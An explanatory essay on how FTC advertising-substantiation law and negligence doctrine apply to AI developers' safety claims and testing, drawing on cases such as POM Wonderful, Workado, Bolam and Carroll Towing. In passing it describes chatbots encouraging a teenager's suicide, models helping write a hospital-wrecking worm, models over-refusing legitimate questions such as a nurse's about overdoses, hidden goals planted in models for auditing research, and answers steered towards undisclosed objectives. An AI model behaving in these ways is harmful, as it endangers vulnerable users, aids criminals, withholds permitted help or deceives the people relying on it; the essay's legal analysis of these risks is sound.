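The sentence expressly claims that the company tested the model and that the results show it is safe. The lawyer also has to look for implied claims. The FTC holds a company responsible for a claim if at least a significant minority of reasonable consumers would probably take it from the advertisement as a whole. Some readers may take "safe" to mean that the chatbot will not encourage a suicidal teenager, and others may think it means that criminals cannot use the chatbot to plan an attack. If the page shows a child doing homework, many will assume that the company tested the chatbot for use by children. The company needs evidence for each reasonable reading, including those it did not intend.

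Only objective claims need substantiation. "The friendliest AI you'll ever meet" is *puffery*, a boast that reasonable buyers do not treat as fact. A lawyer might defend "built with safety in mind" as puffery, but that argument is much weaker for a sentence that begins "our testing shows", because it implies that somebody has measured the model's safety.

### How much evidence the company needs

The modern rule comes from a 1972 case about Un-Burn, a sunburn treatment made by Pfizer. *The Pfizer Reasonable Basis Test*, a law review article, explains that the FTC announced that an advertiser breaks the law if it makes a claim without a reasonable basis, even if the claim is true. According to Quimbee's case summary, *In re Pfizer, Inc*, the company relied on assurances from its medical analysts, its marketing director's review of the medical literature, and a comparison with competitors' advertisements.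 An AI company that borrows its safety wording from a rival's launch page probably could not use that page as evidence for its own claim.

The FTC uses the *Pfizer factors*, which Srinivasan listed in the pomegranate ruling, to decide what counts as a reasonable basis. It considers the product, the claim, the benefit to customers if the claim is true, the harm if it is false, how hard the evidence is to obtain, and how much evidence experts would think reasonable. A false claim about the chatbot could contribute to a death, which is a reason to demand strong evidence. A true one would help parents choose a product. The company can run thousands of simulated conversations cheaply, so it would have little excuse for testing only single questions. Testing whether the model helps novices make a weapon costs far more. The factors have no fixed weights, so careful lawyers could disagree about the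 result.

In a policy statement that still guides its work, the FTC (1984) kept this approach but added a stricter rule for advertisements that mention their evidence. A company that uses phrases such as "tests prove" or "studies show" must have at least the level of support it advertises. Lawyers call such a statement an *establishment claim*, whereas an *efficacy claim* only promises that the product works. Srinivasan explained that a company that cites a specific kind of evidence must have that evidence, while one that refers to scientific proof in general needs enough evidence "to satisfy the relevant scientific community of the claim's truth". A company that says "Our testing shows this model is safe" is probably making the general kind of claim.

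The lawyer could suggest deleting "our testing shows", but even without those words, the FTC usually requires "competent and reliable scientific evidence" for health and safety claims, according to Arnold & Porter's *Has the FTC Changed the Game on Advertising Substantiation* (2011), a law firm's outline. Under the usual definition, qualified people must have done and evaluated the research objectively, using procedures "generally accepted in the profession to yield accurate and reliable results". In the pomegranate case, the FTC demanded clinical trials whether or not a claim said that testing supported it.

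Under the 1984 policy, the FTC may consider tests done after a claim is published when it decides whether to bring a case, how good the earlier evidence was, or how broad an order should be. But later tests cannot replace evidence the company lacked when it made the claim. Approval from an industry review body does not bind the FTC, so a certificate from a group of AI companies would be only as useful as the tests behind it.

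### When the profession has accepted no method

The usual definition of scientific evidence seems to require general acceptance. If evaluators accept no method of proving a model safe, a company cannot meet that condition and cannot lawfully advertise the model as safe. The Pfizer factors seem more lenient, since experts in a young field might consider modest evidence reasonable. Two rulings from 2015 show the limits of each argument.

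POM Wonderful spent more than $35 million on medical research and advertised that its products could treat or prevent heart disease, prostate cancer and erectile dysfunction. In one study, ten patients drank pomegranate juice for a year and nine did not. A measure of plaque in the drinkers' arteries fell by up to 30%. Two larger randomised trials, of 73 and 289 people, found no significant difference overall, but POM kept advertising the 30% figure without mentioning them. For erectile dysfunction, it publicised a nearly significant result from a single unvalidated question and left out a validated 15-question measure, on which the juice had no detectable effect. An AI company does much the same if it advertises its model's best benchmark score and leaves out a better test on which the model did badly.

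Specialists in cardiology and urology told the FTC that POM's claims required randomised trials, while some of POM's experts thought a food should not have to meet that standard. The appeals court had to accept the FTC's factual findings if substantial evidence supported them, so it did not decide which experts were right. POM also argued that such trials were too difficult and expensive. The FTC answered that POM needed trials because of the claims it had chosen to make, and the court agreed. A company that cannot afford the research can make a weaker claim and clearly disclose the limits of its evidence. In POM's advertisements, words like "promising" and "preliminary" did not make those limits clear enough, because the rest of the text was so positive.

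The court did limit how much evidence the FTC could demand in future. The agency had ordered POM not to make any disease claim without at least two randomised trials. Srinivasan held that the FTC had not justified this blanket rule under the First Amendment, and reduced the requirement to one trial. Even if a single excellent trial, supported by other research, convinced every expert in the field, the FTC's rule would have kept that information from consumers.

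In *United States of America v. Bayer Corporation*, Linares (2015) was less willing to let the government's expert set the standard. Bayer advertised that a probiotic supplement, Phillips' Colon Health, helped defend against occasional constipation, diarrhoea, gas and bloating. A 2007 court order already required Bayer to have competent and reliable scientific evidence for such claims, and the government asked Judge Linares to hold it in contempt. Bayer produced nearly 100 scientific articles, mostly about the same species of bacteria rather than its exact product.

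The government's expert, Loren Laine, would accept only a randomised, double-blind, placebo-controlled trial of the exact product in the people it was meant for. Laine knew of no dietary supplement that had such a trial, and was not an expert in probiotics. Two experts for Bayer testified that specialists did not require one. Linares ruled for Bayer. The FTC had told advertisers in its published guidance that there was "no fixed formula" for the number or type of studies, and he held that the government could not use a lone expert to add a requirement that was not in the order.

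An AI company would rather be judged as Bayer was, but its position would differ in two ways. First, Bayer was accused of contempt, so the government needed clear and convincing evidence, and any ambiguity in the order counted in Bayer's favour. In an ordinary case the FTC has a lower burden of proof, and if the commissioners decide the case themselves, an appeals court will defer to their choice between experts, as it did in POM's case. Second, Bayer could cite a consensus report in which probiotics experts agreed that some products had digestive benefits and that supplements did not need randomised trials, an accepted standard lower than the one Laine proposed. AI evaluators have no equivalent report that supports calling a system "safe", and an official could cite the International AI Safety Report and the Singapore Consensus for the view that current tests do not rule out dangerous abilities.

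Without an accepted method for showing that a model is safe, a company can still lawfully make some safety claims, but only those that accepted methods can support. The standard does not drop to whatever the company was able to do. Evaluators accept random sampling, blind marking and margins of error, so a company can use them to support a claim about how often its model failed a particular test. Evaluators have no accepted way to conclude from that result that the model is safe, so a lawyer reviewing the advertisement should reject the claim "this model is safe".

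### The detector sold as 98% accurate

The FTC has applied these rules to a claim about AI performance. Workado sold an "AI Content Detector" that it said could tell with 98.3% accuracy whether a person or a program such as ChatGPT had written a text. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, students in Norway had built the underlying model for an undergraduate thesis and published it online. They had trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. Workado took its 98.3% figure from the students' results on academic text. It marketed the detector mainly for advertising copy and other plain writing, but never tested it on such material.

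The students had also published results for a mix of human and AI-written non-academic text. The model's best overall accuracy was 74.5%, and it recognised only 53.2% of the AI-written text. When the FTC announced the case, it described the results more loosely, giving 53% as the accuracy on general-purpose content and comparing the product to a coin toss. If half the texts were AI-written and both figures came from the same test, the model would have labelled about 96% of the human texts correctly, whereas a coin toss would get about half of them right. Workado's claim was still unsupported, since 74.5% is far below 98%. But a lawyer who reads "accuracy" in a draft advertisement should ask which mistakes the figure includes.

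The case was easy because the students knew who or what had written each test text (researchers call such known answers *ground truth*), so they could count the model's mistakes. Nobody had to settle a dispute about what accuracy meant, and the results that Workado relied on contradicted its advertising. Workado settled without admitting the allegations, so no court tested the FTC's reasoning.

A company that advertises an AI agent as "aligned with your values" has no set of known correct answers to check that claim against. It can show that the agent behaved well in 10,000 simulated tasks, but it has no independent record of how the agent would behave with access to a real bank's computers. People can label individual answers, for example by marking whether a reply contains instructions for self-harm, and researchers can plant a hidden goal in a model and see whether auditors find it. Neither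 method provides a known correct answer about the agent's general tendencies.

The FTC would find it hard to prove an alignment claim false, because there is no ground truth to check it against, but it can instead allege that the company had no reasonable basis for the claim. The company then has to defend an inference that experts do not accept. Uncertainty about a model's behaviour therefore counts against the company, though it might help the company in a lawsuit where an injured person has to prove negligence.

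### The standard in the Workado order

The FTC's *Decision and Order* of 21 August 2025 prohibits Workado from claiming that a detector is effective unless it has "competent and reliable evidence" each time it makes the claim. The evidence must be scientific where professional expertise in the area makes that appropriate. It must also be "sufficient in quality, quantity, and timeliness" to show that the claim is true, judged by "standards generally accepted in the relevant fields" and in light of all the relevant and reliable evidence. Qualified people must have produced and evaluated the evidence objectively, whether or not it has to be scientific, and the profession must generally accept that it gives accurate and reliable results.

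Under the Workado order, professional opinion affects whether the company needs scientific evidence, whether a given test counts, and whether the evidence as a whole is enough. The order's wording may also be slightly stricter than Bayer's. Bayer had to use *procedures* that its profession accepted, which seems to allow a new study built from familiar procedures. In the Workado order, "generally accepted" describes the tests and studies themselves. An official could argue that a new AI benchmark must be generally accepted before a company relies on it, even if its designers used ordinary sampling and statistics. A court might see no real difference, but a company's lawyer negotiating a settlement should ask for Bayer's wording.

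The wording on timeliness and repetition would be hard to satisfy for a company that changes its model every few weeks. As long as a claim stays on its website, the company is making that claim about the current product. It would need to check whether the old results still applied, or state which version it had tested.

Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025), a law firm's note, describes the evidence standards for AI performance claims as still developing. Until they settle, other companies can use the record-keeping rules in the FTC's order against Workado as a checklist, though the rules bind only Workado. Workado must keep its test data, its reasons for choosing its methods and measures, any statistical analysis, and a record of how it kept training material out of the test. It must also keep any evidence that contradicts its claims, and documents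 explaining why the test data suits the product's expected uses, which is a question of construct validity.

Two advocacy groups asked the FTC to require independent testing. The agency declined, although it agreed that good evidence could include such testing. The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025) also described a duty to post a summary of the evidence online within a day of making a claim, but the issued order does not include one. Workado paid nothing under the settlement, but each later violation could cost it up to $53,088.

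### Three claims the lawyer could approve

Suppose the company ran 2,000 simulated conversations in which a user asked for self-harm instructions, and the chatbot gave them in 30. The lawyer could suggest that the marketing team make a claim about that result, compare the chatbot with the previous model, or describe the work the company did.

| Narrower claim | Evidence the company needs |
|---|---|
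| "In 2,000 test conversations about self-harm, this model gave harmful instructions 30 times. Real conversations may go differently." | Complete transcripts, the exact version on sale, a marking rule fixed in advance, and human checks of any AI grader |
| "In the same 2,000 test conversations, this model gave harmful instructions less often than our previous model." | The same settings and grader for both models, a difference too large to blame on chance, and proof that neither model trained on the test |
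| "An outside team spent two weeks trying to make this model help with a cyberattack. It found four ways, and we blocked them. There may be others." | The team's contract and full report, details of its access, and new tests of all four fixes on the version on sale |

The first claim reports a failure rate of 1.5%. A standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 2%, but it applies only to conversations like those in the test. If the company left out an earlier batch with a much higher failure rate, it would be repeating POM's mistake. The warning about real conversations has to appear next to the number, because a reader who sees only the number may take it as a prediction.

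Suppose the previous model gave harmful instructions in 80 of the conversations, or 4%. The new model's rate is 2.5 percentage points lower, with a margin of error of about one point either way, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The lawyer should not let the marketing team shorten the claim to "our safest model yet", because the new model might be worse at resisting a hacker or protecting private information, which these conversations did not test.

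The third claim does not depend on an accepted way to measure the risk of a cyberattack, since it is not a claim that the risk is low. It could still mislead readers if the company denied the outside team the tools that real attackers use, or ended the work as soon as the team began to succeed.

A marketing director may reasonably complain that all three mention failures or invite awkward questions. A parent may complain that none of them settles whether a child should use the chatbot. Adding more tests could help, but they still would not amount to a general assurance of safety.

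### System cards and safety frameworks

Developers often publish a *system card*, a technical document about a model's abilities, risks and test results. Some also publish a safety framework, which describes the tests and safeguards they intend to use. Although neither looks much like an advertisement, a company would be unwise to assume that the label "technical report" exempts them from the rules on advertised claims. The 1984 policy covers objective claims "however conveyed", and in POM's case the FTC challenged press releases and web pages as well as magazine advertisements. The law also prohibits deceptive business practices generally.

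How the law treats a system card depends mainly on its contents and audience. In POM's case, the FTC accepted that not every mention of a study is a claim of scientific proof, and the court stressed that POM had done more than describe research in enough detail for consumers to judge it. A system card that explains a test, reports the bad results and states the test's limits is much closer to that kind of description than a launch page is. The company could also argue that few consumers read system cards, so the contents do not affect what they buy. That argument is weaker if the company sells the model to hospitals or banks whose staff do read them, and fails if the company copies the best score onto the launch page.

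A safety framework contains promises as well as factual claims. If a developer promises not to release a model until outside experts have tested it, and then skips the test, the FTC could treat the broken promise as deceptive without deciding whether the test would have been any good. The agency has long brought similar cases over privacy promises. Vague commitments to "appropriate" testing are harder to enforce, so developers' lawyers have a reason to prefer them. If a statute requires a company to publish its framework, the company can argue that the document is not promotion, but it would still be responsible for repeating a false statement in its marketing.

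### Whether it pays to say nothing

Suppose two companies run the same 2,000 conversations and both find 30 failures. One publishes the result and explains its limits. It then has to keep the records, answer the FTC's questions and see a competitor quote the number. The other makes no safety claim, so it has nothing to substantiate. The rule rewards silence here, even though the public learns more from the first company.

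Critics have raised the same concern about food. The Heritage Foundation's *Time to Reform FTC Advertising Regulation* says that cereal advertisements with health information started a competition that taught consumers more about nutrition. It argues that the possible harm from a mistake was small and the benefit enormous. Srinivasan had a related worry when he rejected the two-trial rule for POM.

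The cereal example is a good argument for letting companies publish narrow results, such as the 30 failures, because a small error in such a figure would do little harm, but it is a poor argument for letting them call a model safe. A family that relied on that claim might leave a vulnerable teenager alone with the chatbot, and the FTC can consider that danger under the Pfizer factors.

Publishing only good results is legally riskier than publishing nothing. POM lost partly because it advertised good results and left out bad ones, and omitting facts can make an advertisement misleading when its other statements make those facts important. The court also upheld the order against POM's former president, Matthew Tupper, who had helped to edit the advertisements, without requiring proof that he knew they were misleading. An executive who reads that ruling may decide to publish nothing. The FTC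 could make that less likely by announcing that it will not challenge a company for accurately reporting a test, its failures and its limits.

### What the FTC is pursuing in 2026

The FTC's current leadership has sent mixed signals about AI. In January 2025, President Trump issued an executive order telling federal agencies to review actions taken under the previous administration's AI policy (DiResta, 2026, *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation*). But later that year, three commissioners, all Republicans, voted unanimously for the Workado order. Crowell & Moring report that one of them, Melissa Holyoak, promised to stop companies from making "false or unsubstantiated representations that harm consumers", while warning against excessive regulation.

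In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement on a different kind of deception, in which AI companies steer their models' answers towards undisclosed objectives, including ideological ones, instead of what users request or reasonably expect. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption* (2026) traces the proposal to an executive order that directed the FTC to explain when federal law overrides state laws requiring changes to truthful AI output. Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) contrasts it with the agency's earlier AI work, which mostly concerned exaggerated claims about what products could do. The public had until 31 July to comment.

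The FTC's proposed policy statement on AI accuracy could affect safety claims because safety training changes a model's answers. A company might advertise a chatbot as "accurate and unfiltered" after training it to withhold correct information about poisons. The further the chatbot departed from what users expected, the more prominent the company's disclosure would have to be, according to Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement*. Most users probably expect a chatbot to refuse to help with a poisoning, so a short notice might be enough. They may not expect it to change the subject whenever they mention a medicine, so that behavior might need a more prominent notice.

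The proposed statement would not create new legal duties by itself, and critics have found it hard to interpret. The International Center for Law & Economics, a research group, told the FTC that the proposal gave a few straightforward examples but otherwise did not identify which practices would break the law. It also criticised the agency for largely avoiding when an AI provider's conduct is protected speech. Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* calls the theory of deception "fairly aggressive" for an administration that wants less AI regulation.

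A company lawyer should not treat this change of emphasis as permission to make broad safety claims. Workado's advertisements ran from 2022 to 2024, and the FTC announced its case in April 2025, after both the claims and the agency's leadership had changed. The order in that case lasts 20 years.

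## Judging whether a developer took reasonable care

Unlike an FTC action against an advertisement, a negligence suit requires an injury, and the injured party normally has to prove that the developer was careless. Suppose a company spends two weeks testing whether its new model can help with cyberattacks, finds nothing alarming and releases the model. Four months later, a criminal uses it to write a computer worm that wrecks equipment in several hospitals. The hospitals sue, arguing that a careful company would have tested longer.

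### What each side must show

The hospitals first have to show that the developer owed them a duty of care. Everyone has a general duty not to injure people or damage property carelessly, but courts disagree about whether it covers harm that a third person does with the defendant's product. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) says that judges now tend to ask whether the defendant could have foreseen the misuse. A developer that has published warnings about AI-assisted cyberattacks would find it hard to argue that one was unforeseeable. But some courts have protected gun manufacturers from liability even for foreseeable misuse, partly because they thought such lawsuits were socially undesirable, and courts could do the same for AI developers.

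The duty of care rarely covers purely financial or emotional harm. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), gives the example of an AI sales agent that malfunctions and defrauds a customer. Under current law, the customer would have no negligence claim against the developer, no matter how careless the testing was. Ramakrishnan wants courts to recognise a duty where a model does something that would be a crime or a deliberate wrong if a person did it.

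If there is a duty, the hospitals must show that two weeks of testing fell below the standard of care. They must also prove that better testing would have prevented the attack. This means showing that longer testing would have revealed the dangerous ability, that the developer would have responded by delaying the model or adding safeguards, and that this response would have stopped this criminal. If each step is 75% likely once the earlier ones have happened, all three together are only 42% likely, so the hospitals lose.

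Judges sometimes relax this requirement. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a woman died after a naval hospital prescribed twice the maximum recommended dose of a drug. Judge Guido Calabresi reasoned that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that accident then happens, a court may infer that the negligence caused it. Ramakrishnan expects judges to give people injured by AI similar leeway. That would help the hospitals only after they had shown that the developer was careless, and experts are most likely to disagree about that.

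In reply, the developer can argue that it tested as thoroughly as its competitors, that no better test existed, or that the criminal would have used another company's model.

### Tugboats without radios

In March 1928 two tugboats were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast when a gale sank two of the barges. The tugs had no working radio receivers, so their crews missed the weather reports that had led other captains to take shelter. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand held that the tugs' owners should have supplied radios even if most of the industry did not. He reasoned that a whole trade may be slow to adopt a useful device, and that some precautions are so important that "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission".

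Lawyers usually cite the case for that principle, but its facts were less extreme and closer to the situation in AI. Hand observed that there was no custom about radios, since some tugs had them and others did not. He wrote that when some owners had thought a radio necessary, a court could at least say "that they were right, and the others too slack". A plaintiff could make the same argument today if one developer tests its chatbot in long conversations and another tests only single prompts.

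The argument worked well for radios because nobody doubted that a storm warning helps a sailor. Some tests an AI developer leaves out may be useless, and a developer with good reason to doubt a test is in a better position than an owner who never bothered to buy a radio. The hospitals would therefore need an expert to explain what the missing test would probably have found, and the judge would first have to admit that opinion under Rule 702 or the state's equivalent.

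### When professional practice decides the case

Courts defer more to the customary practices of doctors than to those of tugboat owners. In most American malpractice cases, the standard of care is what competent doctors in the field customarily do, and the patient needs a medical expert to prove that standard.

English judges developed a similar rule in *Bolam*. John Bolam broke his hips in 1954 during electroconvulsive therapy, which his doctors gave without a muscle relaxant or physical restraints. Some doctors used relaxants routinely, while others avoided them because they carried a small risk of death. The judge asked the jurors whether a responsible body of doctors would have accepted this treatment, and they found for the hospital.

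The House of Lords added in *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997) that a judge may reject a body of expert opinion that has no logical basis, after asking whether its supporters have weighed the risks and benefits. Patrick Bolitho, aged two, suffered brain damage when his breathing failed in hospital. A doctor had negligently failed to come when a nurse called, but testified that she would not have put a tube into his airway even if she had come. The case therefore depended on whether that would also have been negligent, and the experts disagreed. The Lords accepted the opinion that favoured the doctor, and expected that judges would rarely have grounds to reject expert opinion.

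Some American states have a "two schools of thought" doctrine. In *Jones v. Chidester* (1992), a patient blamed nerve damage on a surgeon's use of a tourniquet, and experts disagreed about the technique. The Pennsylvania Supreme Court held that a doctor may follow a method that a considerable number of recognised and respected professionals support, even if others reject it. The doctor has to prove that the method has this support, and a few favourable expert witnesses are not enough.

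Neither country leaves every question of reasonable care to doctors. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court held that doctors must tell patients about significant risks of treatment even if many other doctors would not, because a patient's right to choose is not a matter of medical technique. An English court could similarly leave the design of an AI test to evaluators but decide for itself what a company should tell the parents of a teenage user.

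### Whether AI developers count as a profession

*Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (Choi, 2024) argues that customary care may be a better standard for AI than ordinary reasonableness, which works badly where experts are deeply divided. Software engineers have tried for years to define reasonable development practice, with little evidence that any approach is clearly safer than another. A customary standard would allow for different methods. Developers would still have to testify about what their field does, and courts could still condemn practices that nobody defends.

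The main objection to deferring to AI developers is that they lack the institutions that make deference to doctors acceptable. A careless doctor can be struck off as well as sued. Hurwitz and Lu (2026, *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation*) point out that AI engineers are not a licensed, self-regulating profession, and think this may make American judges less willing to presume that whatever AI companies do is reasonable. English judges have applied *Bolam* to any occupation that requires special skill, so a developer might have a better chance of deference in English courts than in American ones.

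A school of thought would also be hard to define. If five companies train the leading models, each one's practices represent a fifth of the industry, and a company could claim to be a school by itself. Since rival evaluators seldom have an established school's record of results, a two-schools defence could protect almost any test that a company's own staff believed in.

Choi's proposal therefore fits some parts of an evaluation better than others. Red-teamers who have worked for years with a particular technique may deserve some deference on how to use it. Deciding that a model is safe enough to release involves public risk and private profit, and evaluators have no professional tradition of making that decision well. Even under *Bolam*, a judge could ask, as in *Bolitho*, whether the expert opinion has a logical basis. A company that built a chatbot for long conversations but tested it only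 on single prompts would have to explain why that made sense, and the judge could reject the explanation without knowing which test was best.

### The eye test in *Helling v. Carey*

One American court went further and rejected a standard of care that the profession agreed on. Barbara Helling had been seeing two ophthalmologists about her contact lenses since 1959. In 1968, when she was 32, they tested the pressure in her eyes and found that she had glaucoma, which had already destroyed much of her sight. Experts for both sides testified that doctors did not routinely give the pressure test to people under 40, because only about one in 25,000 of them had the disease. A jury found for the doctors, but in 1974 the Washington Supreme Court held them negligent as a matter of law because the test was simple, cheap and harmless.

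The decision was not obviously right. If the test had cost $5, finding one patient would have cost $125,000, and some healthy people would have tested positive and had further examinations unnecessarily. Saving someone's sight may well have been worth that much, but the court did not do the calculation. The next year, Washington's legislature passed a law to restore the professional standard, although the state supreme court later read it narrowly. Few courts elsewhere have followed *Helling*.

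A judge could make the same mistake about an AI test that costs little to run, and overlook the harm that results when a developer acts on the test's errors. If the test marks many harmless answers as dangerous, a developer that relies on it may train the model to refuse a nurse who asks about overdoses.

### Whether another $20 million of testing was worth it

Hand suggested a way to weigh such costs in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), after a barge broke loose in New York Harbor while its attendant was away. If *B* is the burden of a precaution, *P* the probability of an accident and *L* the loss it would cause, leaving out the precaution is negligent when *B* is less than *P* × *L*. For a precaution that only reduces the risk, *P* should be the reduction in probability.

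Suppose the hospitals say that the developer should have spent another $20 million on testing, and the worm did $10 billion of damage. The extra testing would have cost 0.2% of the damage, so reasonable care required it if it would have cut the probability of such an attack by more than 0.2 percentage points.

The hospitals' expert estimates a reduction of one percentage point, which makes the testing worth $100 million. The developer's expert estimates 0.01 points, which makes it worth $1 million. The developer was careless if the first estimate is right but not if the second is, and both experts may be competent. Suppose they agree that there was a 10% chance that the original tests had missed a dangerous ability, and a 50% chance that more testing would have found it in time. They still have to estimate how likely an undetected ability was to lead to a disaster on this scale. An estimate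 of 20% produces the hospitals' figure and 0.2% produces the developer's, and no evaluator has the data to choose between them.

If the extra tests would also have delayed the release and cost the company $30 million in sales, the required reduction in risk rises to 0.5 points. Jurors may overestimate the original risk because they know that the attack happened. Most of them will never see the formula. Under California's standard instruction, they decide how a reasonably careful person would have acted.

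The formula is more useful when the missing precaution was cheap. If the developer could have tried a better prompt for $500,000, even its own expert's estimate would justify the expense, because a reduction of 0.01 points is worth $1 million. A court can therefore find some omissions unreasonable without deciding how likely a disaster was. The formula gives a court much less guidance when a company ran the cheap tests but not the expensive ones.

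### What 107 technology cases show about written standards

Following a published standard may not protect a developer from this argument. Hurwitz and Lu collected 107 American decisions that discuss industry standards, on products from ladders to cars, and found that compliance almost never settles a case in the defendant's favour. They also found that a violation is rarely enough by itself for the plaintiff to win.

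The sample is small and not representative of all lawsuits. The researchers also used ChatGPT to look for patterns in their case summaries and to draft the analysis, which they then revised. But the main finding matches what judges have said since *The T.J. Hooper*, and it does not depend on an exact count.

In *Fillingane v. Siemens* (2002), the Mississippi Supreme Court held that a standard published in 1975 could not by itself prove what the industry knew in 1974. But in *Sappington v. Skyjack* (2008), a federal appeals court let an expert use a later standard to show that a safer design had been feasible. The Raine family's lawyers could similarly argue that OpenAI's later test of long conversations helps show that such testing was possible before GPT-4o's release. The later test does not show that evaluators thought such testing necessary at the time.

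Judges also ask who a standard was written for. Several refused to apply workplace-safety rules to manufacturers because those rules were for employers. A standard for hospitals that use a chatbot may likewise be a poor guide to what the company that trained the model should have done.

Legislators can give compliance more weight. Under a Michigan law that the state's supreme court considered in 2003, a drug company was generally not liable if federal regulators had approved its drug. Texas has a weaker rule for products that meet federal safety standards. An injured person can overcome it by showing that the standard did not adequately protect the public. Pennsylvania, by contrast, does not let the jury hear about compliance in some product cases. Its supreme court reasoned that a product can be defective even if the manufacturer behaved well.

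Hurwitz and Lu are cautious about AI standards because the standards have come so early. Railway and car standards mostly followed years of accidents and recorded what people had learned, whereas standard-setters have published AI frameworks before anyone has much experience to record. Many of these frameworks also describe how a company should organise its work but include little about how a model should perform. A developer could follow one and never check how its chatbot responds when a teenager mentions suicide. Hurwitz and Lu expect courts to use these standards mainly to help experts explain their opinions.

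The history of X-rays shows how that could change practice. Wilhelm Röntgen demonstrated them in 1895, and many doctors at first treated them as an interesting toy. Some worried that jurors would read too much into the pictures, but judges began admitting them in 1897 if a witness could vouch for and explain them. Surgeons were then advised to take X-rays in difficult cases, even if mainly to protect themselves in court. This soon became standard practice, so the courts had helped create the custom by which they later judged doctors.

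AI developers may start running certain tests to protect themselves in lawsuits, as doctors have done with X-rays. But a surgeon who operated on a broken leg could see whether the X-ray had been right, while a developer that runs a test because juries like it may never find out whether the result was meaningful.

### Testing evidence in the chatbot and Tesla cases

The first big chatbot case ended before a court could say much about testing. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies in Florida after her 14-year-old son, who had formed an attachment to one of its chatbots, killed himself. In May 2025 a federal judge refused to dismiss her main claims. In January 2026 the parties agreed to settle that case and four related ones on undisclosed terms. Hurwitz and Lu warn that such early settlements may delay the rulings that other developers and families need, although they may also push companies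 to change their products.

The suits against OpenAI have made testing a central issue. The Raine family alleges that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally overruled safety staff who wanted more time for red-teaming. Another suit, over a man who killed his mother, alleges that Microsoft approved the release through a joint safety board despite knowing that OpenAI had cut the testing short. Ramakrishnan looked for cases in which an AI developer argued in its defence that nobody could have predicted or prevented a model's dangerous behaviour, and found none. Each developer argued instead that it had taken reasonable precautions.

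The families' approach partly avoids the lack of an industry standard. If they can prove that OpenAI planned months of testing and then allowed a week, they don't have to prove how long evaluators generally think testing should take. American courts often treat a company's departure from its own safety policy as evidence of negligence, but not as proof. However, this approach penalises ambitious plans, because a competitor that had planned one week of testing from the start would not have departed from its plan, even if its tests were worse. The Raine case was still pending in December 2026, so no jury had yet assessed OpenAI's account of its testing.

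*Benavides v. Tesla* concerned a 2019 crash in which a Tesla with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring her boyfriend. Tesla wanted to use SAE J3016, an engineering standard that sorts automated driving into levels, to show that Autopilot was a "level 2" system that the driver had to supervise at all times. The plaintiffs asked the judge to exclude the standard as unfairly prejudicial, but she refused. In August 2025 a Florida jury still ordered Tesla to pay more than $240 million, and Tesla said it would appeal.

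The result fits Hurwitz and Lu's finding that standards seldom decide a case, but it is weak evidence about safety testing. SAE J3016 defines terms and does not cover how to test whether drivers will keep paying attention. The jury also considered claims of a defective product and inadequate warnings, which did not require the plaintiffs to prove ordinary negligence. In addition, a verdict does not bind other courts.

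### A rule for obvious malfunctions

If a chatbot encourages a child to commit suicide, it may seem unfair to make the family prove which test the developer should have run. Ramakrishnan proposes a malfunction rule for such cases. A plaintiff who shows that a model behaved in a clearly flawed way could take the case to a jury without further evidence that the developer was careless. The jury could then find for the plaintiff but would not have to. A stronger version would make the developer prove that it had taken reasonable care.

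The idea comes from the old doctrine of *res ipsa loquitur*, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself", which lets jurors infer negligence from an accident that does not normally happen without negligence. Ramakrishnan suggests that courts could define a malfunction as behaviour that would be a serious crime or deliberate wrong if a person did it, or that violates clear public expectations of safety. The rule would also help families who cannot find an independent expert, since many evaluators used to work for AI companies and may still own shares in them.

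A malfunction is strong evidence of carelessness only if careless developers' models malfunction much more often than careful developers' models. Even a model that goes badly wrong just once in 10 million conversations will do so about 100 times in a billion. Suppose half of all developers are careful and all have equally popular products. If careless developers' models malfunction ten times as often as the others, about 91% of malfunctions come from careless developers. If they malfunction only 20% more often, the figure is about 55%, slightly above the 50% of developers who are careless. Evaluators can't yet say which assumption is closer to the truth.

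That uncertainty is a good reason to prefer the weaker version, under which the developer may describe its testing and the jury may believe it. The rule would do little to help the hospitals in the worm case, because the model did what the criminal asked. The hospitals would have to argue that any help with a worm is a malfunction, and the developer could reply that security researchers ask for similar code every day.

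Ramakrishnan considers the objection that plaintiffs would stop looking for evidence the public needs about how companies test. Ramakrishnan replies that plaintiffs would still want this evidence, because proof of serious misconduct can bring punitive damages, and that it would be wrong to make a grieving family pay for an investigation mainly for other people's benefit.

### Strict liability as the alternative

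Under *strict liability*, a developer would pay for the harm its model caused even if it had taken every reasonable precaution. The court would not have to decide how much testing was enough, so the lack of agreement among evaluators would matter much less. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil, whose work Ramakrishnan discusses, argues that strict liability suits AI because some failures come from behaviour that nobody yet knows how to predict or prevent, so a court cannot name a reasonable precaution that the developer left out. A developer that pays for every injury also has a reason to look for better precautions than other companies use.

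American courts apply strict liability to a few abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a town. Van der Merwe and colleagues think frontier AI development could conceivably qualify. But they note that judges rarely add to the list and usually do not hold a manufacturer strictly liable once a dangerous object has left its control. A legislature could make AI developers strictly liable by statute.

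Ramakrishnan replies that a court can call the release itself careless if the remaining risk was too great, even if no further test would have reduced it. In principle, that answers Weil's point about precautions, though jurors would still have to decide how much risk was too much. Ramakrishnan also argues that strict liability would make developers too cautious. A user may ask for code that has many good uses and one criminal use. A developer that has to pay for the crime, but earns nothing from most of the good uses, has a strong reason to refuse everyone who asks for that code. Weil would subsidize beneficial AI to address this, but Ramakrishnan doubts that any government could target the subsidies precisely enough.

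Choi adds that strict liability works best if developers know how to prevent harm at a sensible cost. If they don't, it mostly penalises them, although people who think AI is not ready for release may welcome that.

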